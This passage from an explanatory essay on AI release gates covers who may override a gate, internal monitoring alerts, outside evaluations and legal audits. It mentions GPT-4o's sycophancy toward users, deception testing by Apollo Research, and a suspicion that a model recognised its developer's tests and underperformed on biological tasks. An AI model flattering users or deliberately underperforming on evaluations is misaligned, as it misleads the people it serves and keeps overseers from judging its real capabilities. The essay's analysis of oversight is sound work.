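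The researchers disagree about how to control the growing number of measures. Some would build better tools to run and inspect them, while others would check how closely each one relates to long-term goals such as user retention and revenue. For a chat assistant, relying on retention could repeat the GPT-4o mistake, because people may keep returning to a model that flatters them.

### Who may override a gate

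In OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the policy and recommends safeguards. Someone else makes the decision, so it matters who that person is and whether they have to explain why they disagree with a recommendation.

The person responsible for the launch shouldn't be able to override its gate, because they have the most to gain from a pass. Someone senior without that interest should decide, and sign a statement of the reasons, the estimated *p* and an observation that would show the decision was wrong. Stopping a release should take less authority than approving one, because an unnecessary one-day pause usually does little harm, while a wrong release may be irreversible.

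OpenAI applies this principle to its internal monitoring. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't need an executive's approval to do so.

Overrides also provide evidence about the gate. If a company released ten candidates that had failed the gate and nine did well, the gate is probably too strict or is testing the wrong thing. If six did badly, the problem is the people granting the overrides. Both conclusions require counting every override, including the embarrassing ones.

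Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Outside tests are most useful when they disagree with the developer's. thezvi notes that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed slightly worse results on some biological tasks, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and underperformed. The results don't establish that, but a gate meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability shouldn't rely on the lower of two conflicting scores.

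Evaluators who work inside a company could see more, including the scores of candidate models that are never released. They could compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same test of honest reporting and say whether the standard for release had changed. They would need access to failed runs, draft thresholds and the reasons for overrides, and the right to publish unwelcome conclusions. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research and three other organisations gives outsiders some of this access, though critics consider it too limited.

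An audit required by law, as in Illinois, happens whether or not the developer invites it, but its value for release decisions depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who only checked that OpenAI had followed its procedures in April 2025 would probably have approved the GPT-4o launch, because the procedures included no test for sycophancy. To find the mismatch, the auditor would have had to ask what OpenAI expected to happen to users and what evidence supported that expectation.
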